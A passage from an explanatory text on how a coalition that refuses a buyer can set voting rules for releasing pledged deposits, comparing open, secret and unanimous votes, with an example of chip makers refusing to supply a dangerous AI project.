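A coalition can leave room for good offers by allowing members to release all the deposits together. The voting rule then determines which offers get through:

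| Rule for ending the refusal | What the buyer must pay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open vote, eight of ten in favour | Almost nothing, with conditional offers | The buyer captures the vote |
| Secret vote, eight of ten in favour | 640 | Two members may get nothing |
| Unanimous vote | 800 | One member can block a good offer |

The secret vote seems the best compromise when the members are the main people affected. The ten members could still approve a deal that was worth 700 to the buyer but cost them 800. But the vote would stop the cheapest purchases, and one stubborn or mistaken member could not keep the other nine in a refusal they regretted. The rule works only if a member cannot recover her deposit any other way and the buyer cannot find out how she voted.

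None of these votes includes outsiders. If a group of chip makers refuses to supply a dangerous AI project, they may protect millions of people who have no say in the decision. A price that satisfies every chip maker could still be far too low to cover the harm to those people. A refusal can also hurt outsiders, for instance by keeping a useful medical system from patients, and the members may have little reason to consider that loss.
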